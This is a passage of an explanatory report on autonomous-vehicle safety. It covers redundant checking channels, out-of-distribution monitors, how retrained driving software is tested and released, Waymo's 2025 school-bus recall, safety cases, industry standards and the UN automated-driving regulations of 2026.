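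Voting is an alternative for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake. But Mobileye points out that if three systems propose turning left, turning right and going straight, there is no majority. Its solution has a Primary system that makes a proposal, a Guardian that judges whether the proposal is valid, and a Fallback whose proposal the car uses if the Guardian rejects the Primary's.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, give a theorem for this arrangement. If each system fails with a probability of at most *ε*, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability proportional to *ε²*. When the Primary is wrong, the car fails if the Guardian wrongly accepts it, or if the Guardian rejects it and the Fallback is also wrong. When the Primary is right, the car fails only if the Guardian wrongly rejects it and the Fallback is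 wrong. Each of these three cases requires two mistakes, so the total probability is at most *3ε²*. With *ε* at 1 in 10,000, that is 3 in 100 million, provided the failures are independent.

BMW's car uses a related design. A "comfort channel" normally drives, using combined data from all the sensors. Three simpler channels each track objects with only one kind of sensor (camera, lidar or radar) and check whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If at least two find a violation, the car switches to a fallback trajectory. Because each of these channels uses only one kind of sensor, a mistake in combining the data cannot affect all three.

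*The Safety Shell* (2023), which compares several such architectures, explains that a checker with its own world model can catch the main system's perception errors only if its model does not have the same errors at the same time. A false alarm from the checker can also send the car to the fallback when nothing is wrong.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

Another kind of monitor checks whether the learned system's input resembles the training data. It could warn when the network is likely to fail, even if it cannot identify what the network has missed.

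*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace system in which a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft, using camera images to estimate its distance from the centre line. Three monitors estimate the same distance, one from satellite positioning, one from conventional image processing that looks for the painted line, and one from measured acceleration. A fourth checks whether the image resembles the training data. The system uses whichever position monitor is most confident and can slow or stop the aircraft. The fourth monitor helps the aircraft resume after such an intervention.

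The engineers deliberately trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These were demonstrations, and Cofer gives no rates for missed dangers or false alarms. The monitors' task was also easier than it would be in a car. A taxiway does not move, so a monitor can check the camera against satellite positioning and a map, but those cannot detect a child stepping off the kerb.

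A detector of this kind may also fail together with the network it watches, as UNISafe did in Cao and Bansal's sliding-car test.

False alarms are the other problem. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of familiar images would raise 360 false alarms an hour at ten images a second. Requiring five flagged images in a row would nearly eliminate them if the errors were independent, since 0.01⁵ is one in ten billion. But consecutive images show almost the same scene, so a shadow that causes one false flag will probably keep causing them for the next half-second. A developer has to measure the rate on whole drives, because the rate on a shuffled set of images is a poor guide to how often the car would brake.

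### What the companies have built

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an "independent onboard validation layer" that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. The layer is AI-based, which makes it harder to analyse than a fixed rule. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019), by contrast, recommends that the supervising channel be deterministic and transparent. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai explained the company's caution about single networks by saying that even the best AI models "still hallucinate".

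It is unclear how independent the validation layer is. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one encoder fuses the camera, lidar and radar data, and a second model interprets camera images. Both feed a single decoder, which generates the car's trajectories and signals for validating them. If the shared encoder overlooks a cyclist, the decoder may generate a trajectory through the cyclist and validation signals that don't reveal the error. Neither post explains whether the validation layer has its own perception. An older page, Let's Talk Self-Driving's *Waymo’s Backup Systems*, describes separate collision avoidance systems that scan the road ahead and behind, and slow or stop the car if the main system misses an object.

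Waymo also uses an AI "Critic" to find bad driving in its records, and warns that without one the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo explains in its 2025 post that the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so all three could miss a kind of hazard that this model represents badly. Fox News reports that a second onboard computer can bring a Waymo car to a safe stop if the first fails. This protects against hardware failure, but not against both computers misreading the street in the same way.

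Zoox (2026) claims independence more clearly. Its robotaxis have an extra collision-checking layer that uses "its own perception and algorithms" to decide whether the main system's trajectory is safe, and can intervene. *Senior Machine Learning Engineer*, a Zoox job advertisement, adds that this layer processes raw data from the vehicle's sensors with both geometric algorithms and deep learning. The layer therefore seems to have separate software but share at least some sensors with the main system. It could have caught a mistake like the one at Tempe, but might not help if heavy spray blinded the sensors.

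The Next Web (2026) reports that three weeks before Zoox published its safety framework, the company recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because one had failed to detect heavy smoke and driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. A collision checker might not react to smoke either, because there may be nothing solid in the car's path, so two channels can miss the same hazard even when they look for different things.

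Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes one subsystem that can drive using cameras alone and another that can drive using only radar and lidar. Each builds a complete model of the surroundings. Mobileye claims that this reduces the driving data needed to validate perception from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. As in BMW's example, this reduction depends on the two subsystems failing independently.

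NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* describes a layer in the motion planner that works with any driving software and blocks unacceptable actions, with guarantees that the company says are mathematically proven. The layer guards against bad planning but not against missed obstacles.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the Zoox framework reflects the company's own method and assumptions and is not an independent certification. BMW's method underpinned a regulatory approval, but the numbers in the paper are illustrative. Waymo claims a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that figure is for the whole car and can't show how much the validation layer contributes. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how often each checker intervenes,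 how often it does so wrongly, and how often both channels miss the same hazard, but the Waymo and Zoox posts give none of these figures.

### The case for a single network

Some developers think one network should handle the whole driving task. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the British company Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities. Tesla used to build its software in modules because they were easier to debug, but its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that writing human values into code had proved "really difficult".

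Their strongest argument against adding a checker is that a crude second channel will brake when nothing is wrong, and hard braking can cause a crash. The trade-off is easy to calculate for channels that each miss 1 hazard in 10,000 and raise a false alarm in 1 harmless scene in 10,000, if all errors are independent:

| Arrangement | Misses a real hazard | Brakes for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
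| Two channels, either can brake | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Three channels, two must agree | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 33 million |

A checker that can brake on its own corresponds to the second row. It nearly eliminates misses but doubles the false alarms, and a car passes far more harmless scenes than hazardous ones. Suppose the main system misses a serious hazard once in 100,000 hours, and the checker catches every such miss but brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours. The car makes 100 needless emergency stops for every useful one. If more than 1 in 100 of those needless stops causes a crash as bad as the one prevented, which is plausible on a motorway with a truck close behind, the checker does more harm than good.

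Uber's record shows that following drivers are a hazard. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not attribute these collisions to false braking, so they do not show how many collisions a checker's false braking would cause.

Uber also tried the opposite solution, limiting braking, delaying it by a second and switching off the factory system. This reduced false braking but left the car with almost no protection when its main software was wrong. A system with three voting channels avoids both extremes but needs more sensors, computers and engineering. A gentler first response also helps, as on the taxiing aircraft, where slowing down gives the monitors time to gather more evidence before they trigger a stop.

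Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz dispute that one large network would make the best use of several sensors. In their mathematical example, three sensors err independently at a rate *ε*, and the camera data is much harder to interpret than the radar and lidar data. Separately trained networks for each sensor, combined by a vote, reach an error proportional to *ε²*. A single network trained on all the data stays at *ε* for about *1/ε* times as long as it takes to learn the camera data alone, because it learns to rely on radar and lidar and needs the camera only in the rare cases where those two disagree.

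This result is based on invented data and comes from the leaders of Mobileye, which sells the alternative, so it does not settle how real driving networks behave. Mobileye also keeps an end-to-end network that outputs driving commands directly, as one of several redundant components. In that arrangement, a single network could drive most of the time without also having to catch its own mistakes.

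## How a learned change is tested, approved and released

Partitions, monitors and shields stop a learner from interfering with the brakes while both are running. With fleet retraining, learning finishes before the updated model drives a vehicle, so engineers can test the model in between, though each test catches only some faults.

### Where the learning happens today

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) calls its driving software "constantly learning", but the learning loop that Waymo describes elsewhere runs on its simulator and its AI Critic, not on the cars. A recall report that the company filed in December 2025 is firmer evidence that the cars don't teach themselves on the road. It identifies the defective software by release date and estimates that all 3,067 cars running it had the defect, which would make little sense if each car had been changing its own weights.

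Makers of driver-assistance systems also improve them through software releases, but some adaptation happens on the vehicle. For example, comma.ai's openpilot, whose code is public, includes a routine that estimates during driving how strongly a particular car responds to steering torque, and keeps the estimate within preset limits. The routine is closer to the tyre-grip filter than to online learning, because it estimates a property of the car and does not change the driving network.

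### From the driving log to the street

The developer first chooses the data. Waymo does this partly with its Critic, which finds scenes and turns some of them into test cases. Choosing the data can reveal that the fleet has encountered too few wheelchairs or too little snow. But a search for alarming scenes may miss mistakes that look like good driving. For example, a car may stop for a school bus, wait a few seconds and pull away smoothly but too soon, without braking hard or coming close to anybody.

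After training, the developer scores the new model on data it has not seen. A failed training run is obvious from the average score, but a rare fault may not be. If school buses appear in 1 of every 10,000 test scenes, a model that gets every one of them wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points from its score. Developers therefore also feed the new model sensor data from past incidents, one by one, to see what it would have done. This replay is good at catching the return of a known fault, but the other road users in a recording cannot react to the new model. If the model would have moved off two seconds earlier, the recorded pedestrian still walks as before.

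Simulated road users can react to the car. Waymo (2026) describes a generative model that starts from a real event and continues it with invented camera and lidar images, for example to test how the car evades a vehicle coming the wrong way. The company's software has driven billions of virtual miles. Simulation can supply dangerous scenes that a fleet would rarely meet, but the scenes are only as accurate as the simulator. Waymo uses its simulator both to train the driving software and to test it, so the same simulator error can affect both. If simulated pedestrians always step back when a car creeps forward, the software can learn to creep in training and then pass its test because the pedestrians step back there too.

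In silent running, which Tesla calls shadow mode, the candidate model runs alongside the active model on cars in service. It receives live sensor data and outputs commands, but only the active model controls the car. The car records where their commands differ. Silent running reveals the candidate's errors on real streets without putting anyone at risk, and shows how long the candidate takes to run on the car's chip.

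Silent running misses faults that depend on the car's own behaviour. At the crossing described earlier, more pedestrians waited for a car that held its speed than for one that slowed. If the active model slows, the test can't show how pedestrians would have responded to a candidate that would have held its speed. Small errors also don't add up, because the active model keeps correcting the car's position. A candidate that would drift 2 cm towards the kerb in every cycle differs from the active model by only 2 cm each time, but if it were in control at ten cycles a second, the car would be a metre off after five seconds.

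Before releasing a safety-relevant update, Waymo checks it against twelve acceptance criteria, and a governance structure guides the decision. In a staged release, the developer then gives the update to a few cars and adds more if nothing goes wrong. This is the first test in which real people respond to the new model's driving, but so few cars may not encounter a rare situation.

Monitoring continues after the whole fleet has the update. Counting crashes is slow, so regulators are also interested in leading indicators, which measure risky driving before anybody gets hurt. GlobalAutoRegs, a catalogue of vehicle regulation documents, summarises a European Commission paper of October 2026 that tested some of these indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning it would rank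 a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But this measure would not flag an illegal pass of a stopped bus on an empty road.

If monitoring finds a fault, the developer can roll the fleet back to the previous version, which undoes the new version's fixes along with any faults it introduced.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In 2025 Waymo released software that sometimes failed to keep its vehicles stopped. The company described the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

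| 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend |
| Mid-September | The release reaches the fleet broadly |
| 22 September | A car slows to 8 km/h for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts (the first known case) |
| October | Engineers study the rising number of cases, find the cause and write a fix |
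| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release the fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the report |

The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After the threat model supplying predictions to this unchanged feature was updated, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road. Waymo does not state whether the new prediction method was a retrained network or new code. The fix keeps the car from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped.

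Silent running could in principle have caught this fault, since a candidate that proposed driving on while the active model waited would have left a clear disagreement in the log. Waymo does not disclose whether it used silent running for this release. The four weeks of gradual release before mid-September did not reveal the problem, and a rough calculation suggests why. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that its cars navigate thousands of school bus encounters a week. If the number is 2,000, the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault over about seven weeks amount to roughly one in 1,200 encounters. A developer would then need about 3,600 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. The whole fleet, running the candidate silently, would reach that number in under two weeks, while 5%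 of the fleet would take 36 weeks. Citations undercount the cases, but even if the true rate was five times higher, 5% of the fleet would still have needed about seven weeks.

Outsiders noticed the problem soon after the release was deployed everywhere. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report of a Waymo car passing a bus in Atlanta on 22 September, the date of Waymo's first known case.

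The recall put the defect and the remedy on the public record, where others could check whether the remedy worked. It did not bring any cars into a garage, because Waymo owned them all and had already updated them.

### After the fix

On 20 November the Austin school district complained of five more violations since 5 November, when Waymo had told it that the software updates were in place. Carrier Management (2025) reports that one car had driven past while a student was still in the road. These five cases are weak evidence against the fix, since some cars did not receive it until 17 November. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) shows that on 24 November the regulator was asking Waymo whether it had made an appropriate fix. The school district's letter listed 19 incidents, so at least seven were not among the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault. Police may not have issued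 citations for them, or they may have had other causes.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a four-hour test in early December, for which the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot. Two or three more violations followed, and the total reached 24 by mid-January 2026. A four-hour test can show that a car recognises a bus, but it includes too few encounters to rule out a fault that occurs once in hundreds.

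At least one of the later violations had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January, then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Replaying old cases through the driving software would not have revealed this fault, because a person gave the wrong answer. A test of the whole service would have had to include the remote staff.

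In November 2026 the regulator opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the fix, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence that the fix worked, because that period includes the summer holidays and a citation usually depends on a camera or a police officer. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the regulator wants to identify what caused the later incidents.

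Waymo could instead have rolled back to the software it used before 20 August, but its recall report describes only the new fix. A rollback might not have ended the violations. Atlanta's schools counted nine since May 2025, according to Blad, so some may have involved older software. Outsiders can rarely check this kind of decision. In a separate investigation, after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, the regulator asked for every relevant design change in three years, whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version each time, and what changes it planned for the next 120 days. The public copy of Waymo's reply leaves the answers blank.

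### Rules on changing an approved vehicle

UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, is binding in the countries that apply it. These include Japan and the members of the European Union, but not the United States or China. The regulation requires a carmaker to have a certified management system for updates. Before each update, the carmaker must determine whether the change affects anything an authority has approved and, if so, go back to that authority. The regulation treats an update as a package that moves the software to a new version. Weights that a car has changed by itself don't come in a package or have a version number, so these procedures would be difficult to apply to online learning.

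The regulation also requires that a car can restore its previous software, or reach a safe state, if an update fails or is interrupted. This protects against a faulty installation, but would not have helped with Waymo's August release, which installed correctly.

The UN forum that writes these regulations, WP.29, has separate guidance on AI, UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). Its published summary states that AI software updates "shall not significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification". Despite the word "shall", the guidance is not binding. Its drafters first proposed a resolution, then retitled it as guidance because the text was not mature enough. Canada and the European Commission saw no need for the forum to endorse it at that stage. The word "significantly" is important because it can be hard to tell in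 advance whether a change is significant. Waymo's change to its prediction method, for example, may have looked minor until it interacted with the rule about priority vehicles.

Regulators have known about on-vehicle learning since at least 2021. At a meeting that year, recorded under GRVA's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), Russia's expert proposed treating AI as ordinary software with no design requirements of its own. The expert from the European parts suppliers' association, CLEPA, disagreed with the Russian expert's claim that nobody can verify how AI performs, and named continuous learning at "Vehicle Identification Number (VIN) level", meaning in one individual car, as an issue for regulation. The meeting ran out of time. Definitions are also still changing, and the UN group's list of terms, UNECE's *Artificial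 Intelligence* (2026), was updated in May.

The forum now has a regulation, No. 185, for approving whole automated driving systems, and is planning a second phase of work on it. GlobalAutoRegs lists "software parameter adaptation" and "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for that phase. The latter topic presumably concerns how large a change must be before it needs a new approval. Draft amendments are due by January 2029.

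The Netherlands proposed a different approach in October 2026. Under the plan, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, a manufacturer would run an AI management system covering its data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. Regulators would deal with these processes and would not need to re-approve each model update. The proposal is a presentation to a working group and has no legal force. Manufacturers may also be wary of another layer of certification. In September, industry associations objected to a different plan, which they said would double or triple the number of management system approvals.

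The school bus case suggests that neither approach is enough by itself. Waymo already had a process, with twelve criteria and a governance structure, and if it followed that process, the faulty release passed. An official test of each new model would have caught the fault only if examiners had staged enough encounters with stopped buses in which the software might classify the car as blocking the way. The Dutch plan would at least let a carmaker release a fix without waiting for official approval.

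In the United States, a manufacturer needs no federal approval to release an update. The regulator acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. In July 2026 it began revising its guidance on automated driving, and one proposed topic is monitoring and improvement after deployment. The revised guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

China exercises more control before an update is released. In February 2025 its industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to file over-the-air updates with the ministry before releasing them, and to get approval first if an update changes the vehicle's approved technical parameters. A mandatory national standard on vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, took effect in January 2026.

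Aviation authorities are more cautious about learning in service. EASA's concept paper applies only to models frozen at approval. It covers only "assistance to human" and "human-AI teaming" and leaves "advanced automation" to a later document. It therefore offers no method for approving a model that learns in flight, or one that flies without a human. EASA describes the paper as not yet definitive guidance, but can refer to it in individual certification projects until formal rules exist. The FAA wants separate assurance methods for systems that keep learning, but this position comes from a roadmap, which is not a regulation.

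### What the delay costs

Waymo repaired the last car 56 days after the first known school bus case. It took 38 days to find the fault, write a fix and decide to release it, and only six more to install the fix on the first cars.

Learning on the vehicle would probably not have been faster. Nothing bad happened to a car that passed a bus, so it had no error to learn from, and a citation went to the company rather than into the car's network. A learner that treated an uneventful trip as a success might have become more likely to pass buses. Online learning has the advantage when the car can measure its own mistake within seconds, as it can with grip on ice. Adjusting a bounded parameter can handle that without changing the network.

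Waymo could have reduced the danger sooner by restricting service. The Austin district demanded that it stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the cars complied with the law. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient. The restriction would have removed about eight hours of service a day, but it could have started the next morning without testing because it would not have changed how the cars drove.

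Because Waymo released one model to every car, the whole fleet had the fault. The fix later reached every car in 12 days, including cars that had never encountered a school bus. Using one model also let Waymo define the defective cars by a range of release dates. If each car had been learning on its own since August, the company would have had to test 3,067 different models to find the defective ones, and a fix that worked on one might have failed on another.

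## The safety case and the rules before deployment

Somebody has to judge whether the results of replay, simulation and silent running together justify putting the vehicle on the road. Engineers set out the grounds for that judgement in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops before it reaches anyone on a crossing". The evidence may be a test result, a proof or a service record. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including its assumptions. *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, proposes that developers submit a safety case report to the regulator, which would leave them free to choose their own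 methods of assurance. The developer's report would describe the vehicle and its operation, and include safety analyses, test results and evidence of how the company manages safety.

A safety argument can have faulty logic or a false premise, and a premise that was true at approval can become false later. For example, "pedestrians at this junction walk" may stop being true when a school opens nearby and children start running across the road.

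### A safety case for a car that learns walking speeds

Take a level 4 car that carries passengers in one mapped district at up to 36 km/h, in dry and wet weather but not on snow or ice. Its threat model includes a cap on how fast pedestrians move, which the learner can set anywhere between 1.5 and 4.6 m/s at each junction. A shield with fixed rules uses the cap to work out which commands are safe. The top claim is that the car is acceptably safe in that district, under those conditions, while the learner is running. Four sub-claims support it:

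| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The learner cannot delay control | The learner has its own partition, and the control loop never waits for it | Worst-case timing analysis, timing tests under full load, injected faults |
| The monitor acts in time | The monitor has its own perception and brakes while the car can still stop | Measured delay from sensor to brakes, staged crossings, road data on hazards that both channels miss |
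| The filter's model covers the intended conditions | The shield is safe for every cap in the range, and people and roads stay within the assumed limits | A proof, braking tests, road data on walking speeds |
| Updates stay within bounds | A fixed gate checks every new cap before the shield uses it | A test of every possible value, false data, drives with the cap at its floor |

**Timing.** Suppose the control loop runs ten times a second, and the training job runs beside it at full load for eight hours without causing a late cycle in 288,000. As with the 299 quiet crossings earlier, seeing no events in *n* trials shows only that the rate is below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The test therefore cannot rule out an average of one late cycle every 2 hours and 40 minutes. The developer also needs a worst-case analysis, and a control loop that continues with the last accepted cap when the learner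 is late.

**The monitor.** At 10 m/s, a car that might accelerate at 2 m/s² during a 0.3-second delay before braking at 6 m/s² needs 12.5 m to stop. If the delay is 0.5 seconds, perhaps because the brakes respond slowly on a cold morning, the car needs 15.3 m. A monitor that triggered at 12.5 m would then let the car hit the obstacle at about 21 km/h. The developer therefore has to measure the delay on the real car, fully loaded and at low temperatures.

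A proof can show that the shield is safe for every cap in the range if nobody exceeds the cap and the brakes deliver 6 m/s², but it cannot show that either condition holds. If 3,000 emergency stops on wet roads all reach 6 m/s², the developer can claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would fall short. Ordinary driving provides almost no such evidence, because a gentle stop does not show how hard the car could have braked. Most of these tests should therefore be done on a track.

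**Updates.** If the learner sends the cap as a 16-bit number, there are only 65,536 possible messages, and a test rig sending ten a second can try them all in under two hours. Sequences of messages are harder to cover. A cap that jumps up and down every second could make the car brake and release repeatedly, even though each value is legal. An adaptive controller destroyed an X-15 aircraft by oscillating. The developer should therefore also limit how often the cap may change and test sequences chosen to cause trouble.

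*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends describing the boundary between a learned component and the rest of the system in an explicit contract. For the walking-speed cap, the contract would specify the unit, the junction, the time of the last observation, the uncertainty and a way to report "unknown". Engineers would update the contract along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. The paper is a research agenda, but the proposal would help a reviewer see which of the shield's assumptions come from the learner.

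The car could be unsafe even if all four sub-claims are true. A remote assistant could give it a wrong answer, as happened in Austin, or a truck could follow it too closely. A reviewer should look for gaps like these early, because more evidence for the four sub-claims would not fill them.

### Fault injection

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose and checking whether the safeguards respond as designed. Larson and colleagues did this when they made the F-15 network's simulated command jump to its extreme. For the car in the example, the developer could inject these faults:

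| Injected fault | Response that supports the sub-claim |
|---|---|
| The training job never finishes, or floods the memory that control uses | No control cycle is late |
| The learner's operating system crashes | The shield keeps the last accepted cap, then moves to the most cautious one |
| The camera repeats one image under fresh time stamps | The monitor detects that the picture has stopped changing and slows the car |
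| A tester deletes a pedestrian from the main object list | The monitor detects the pedestrian itself and brakes |
| The brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 6 | The car detects the shortfall and slows down |
| The learner sends the cap in km/h | The gate rejects it, because every legal cap in km/h is 5.4 or more |

If the safeguards catch 300 faults chosen at random from a list, the developer can claim that they would catch more than 99% of the faults on that list. The claim does not cover faults missing from the list. Testing faults in pairs also takes a long time, because a list of 200 faults contains 19,900 pairs. At five minutes a pair, one rig would need 69 days to test them all, even if the faults always occurred at the same point in the drive.

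### Why driving alone is not enough

A developer might prefer to skip the argument and show that the car has driven a long way without killing anyone. Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile. The probability of none in *n* miles is *e^(−rn)*. The largest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this probability falls to 5%. Then *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the upper bound on the rate is about

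*r = 3/n*.

Showing fewer than one death per 100 million miles therefore takes 300 million miles without a death. That rate is only slightly better than the average on US roads, which has been about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in recent years. A developer with 30 test cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would need 137 years to cover the 300 million miles. One death raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and two raise it to about 630 million.

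Many good cars would also fail a test that requires 300 million miles without a death. A car with half the target death rate would have a 78% chance of failing.

The miles also have to cover the conditions in the claim. If 1 mile in 100 is on a wet night, 300 million miles include 3 million wet-night miles. Driving those without a death shows only that the death rate on wet nights is below 100 per 100 million miles.

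Counting less serious crashes is quicker than counting deaths. If injuries are 100 times as frequent as deaths, 3 million miles without one would support a claim about injuries. The developer has to assume a ratio of deaths to injuries to conclude anything about deaths, and the human ratio may not hold for software. For example, the Cruise robotaxi drove on with a person under it, which a human driver who knew the person was there would be unlikely to do.

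A safety case makes it easier to estimate the rate of a rare event by breaking it into more frequent ones, such as late control cycles, weak brakes and missed detections. Combining their rates requires assumptions about how independent these events are, and even a small dependence between them can dominate the result. Road miles remain valuable because they can reveal hazards that the safety case omitted.

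### What a software change does to the evidence

A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day covers 300 million miles in 500 days. If the developer releases new software every eight weeks, each version covers about 34 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles show only that the version's death rate is below about 9 per 100 million miles. If earlier versions' miles count for nothing, the developer never reaches the target, however long the fleet drives. Counting them in full assumes that none of the changes made the car more dangerous, which is what the evidence was supposed to show.

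A safety case lets the developer ask which evidence a particular change affects:

| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| The learner moves a cap from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s | None, if the original evidence covers the whole range |
| The designers raise the ceiling from 4.6 to 6 m/s | The proof for the new values and the gate tests |
| The developer installs a retrained perception network | Timing, detection rates and hazards missed by both channels |
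| The car gets a different computer chip | Timing analysis and fault injection |
| The car gets different tyres | Braking tests and any threshold that uses their results |

The strongest argument for bounded online learning is that the developer can make one safety case covering every value the learner may choose, so the evidence remains valid after an update on the road. Nobody can do this for a network with millions of freely changing weights.

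The table is only as reliable as the developer's map of which components depend on which. In Waymo's school bus fault, a new prediction method disrupted an unchanged feature for priority vehicles. An engineer who renewed evidence only for the changed component would have missed the fault. The developer has to trace the data from the changed component to every part that uses it, and test those parts as well.

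### What the technical standards add

Several standards guide this work and cover different parts of the problem. They are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

| Standard | Edition | Main contribution | Learning after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems | Treats a change as something to analyse before release |
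| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards that arise although nothing has broken | Calls for monitoring in the field, with no method for models that change on the vehicle |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | AI in road vehicles, including data and assurance arguments | Covers monitoring and retraining, but gives no ready method for approving weights that change on the vehicle |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | What a safety case for an autonomous product must address | Requires the case to cover changes in learned behaviour |
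| ASTM F3269 | Revised 2021 | Runtime monitors and backups for complex aircraft functions | Can bound a function that learns, but sets no rules for the learning |

ISO 26262 is most relevant to the timing claim, through freedom from interference. It also requires a safety case and recommends fault injection. MISRA, the group behind widely used coding rules for vehicle software, published guidelines for ISO 26262 safety arguments in 2019 and a structured argument for functional insufficiencies in 2020. Its *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) describes both, along with the work it later began on arguments for cars at levels 4 and 5.

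ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in the design or performance of a system that is working as its developer built it. A camera network that overlooks a person in dark clothing has such a weakness, although no part is broken. Under the standard, the developer sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then tries to shrink the hazardous groups. US regulators have adopted the term. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that NHTSA, in a letter of 8 July 2026, complained that driverless cars were entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and called the problem a "functional insufficiency". For the car in the example, ISO 21448 is most relevant to the claim that the filter's model covers the intended conditions.

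ISO/PAS 8800 extends both of these standards to AI. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 guides the choice of training data and the argument that a trained component meets its safety requirements, so it is most useful for fleet retraining.

UL 4600 centers on the safety case. It lists the topics that the case must address, but leaves the choice of design and test methods to the developer and sets no minimum mileage. It also calls for the developer to track measurements that could show that a claim in the case has become false. It deals with learning after deployment more directly than other road vehicle standards do, but leaves the developer to make the argument that changes stay safe.

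ASTM F3269 applies the Simplex idea to aircraft functions that are too complex to verify fully, so the safety evidence is about the monitor, the switch and the backup. This approach does not help when learning changes the monitor's own threat model, as it does with the walking-speed cap, so the example needs a separate sub-claim about updates.

### The UN framework of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel texts on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the United States joined China, Japan and Europe in voting for the measure.

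The two texts have different legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Countries that apply a UN Regulation are bound by it and recognise each other's approvals. The European Union, Japan and South Korea belong to this system. A Global Technical Regulation is a template that each country may put into its own law, and it is the only one of the two open to the United States and China. A country that decides it cannot adopt the template must notify the forum in writing and explain why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

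Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put its entry into force roughly a month away, but the formal notice by the United Nations (2026) sets a longer timetable. The Secretary-General issued the notice on 30 July 2026, and the Regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. It would enter into force on the day of its adoption, except in countries that had objected or had chosen not to apply it yet.

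Both texts cover cars at level 3 and above, and both have four main parts:

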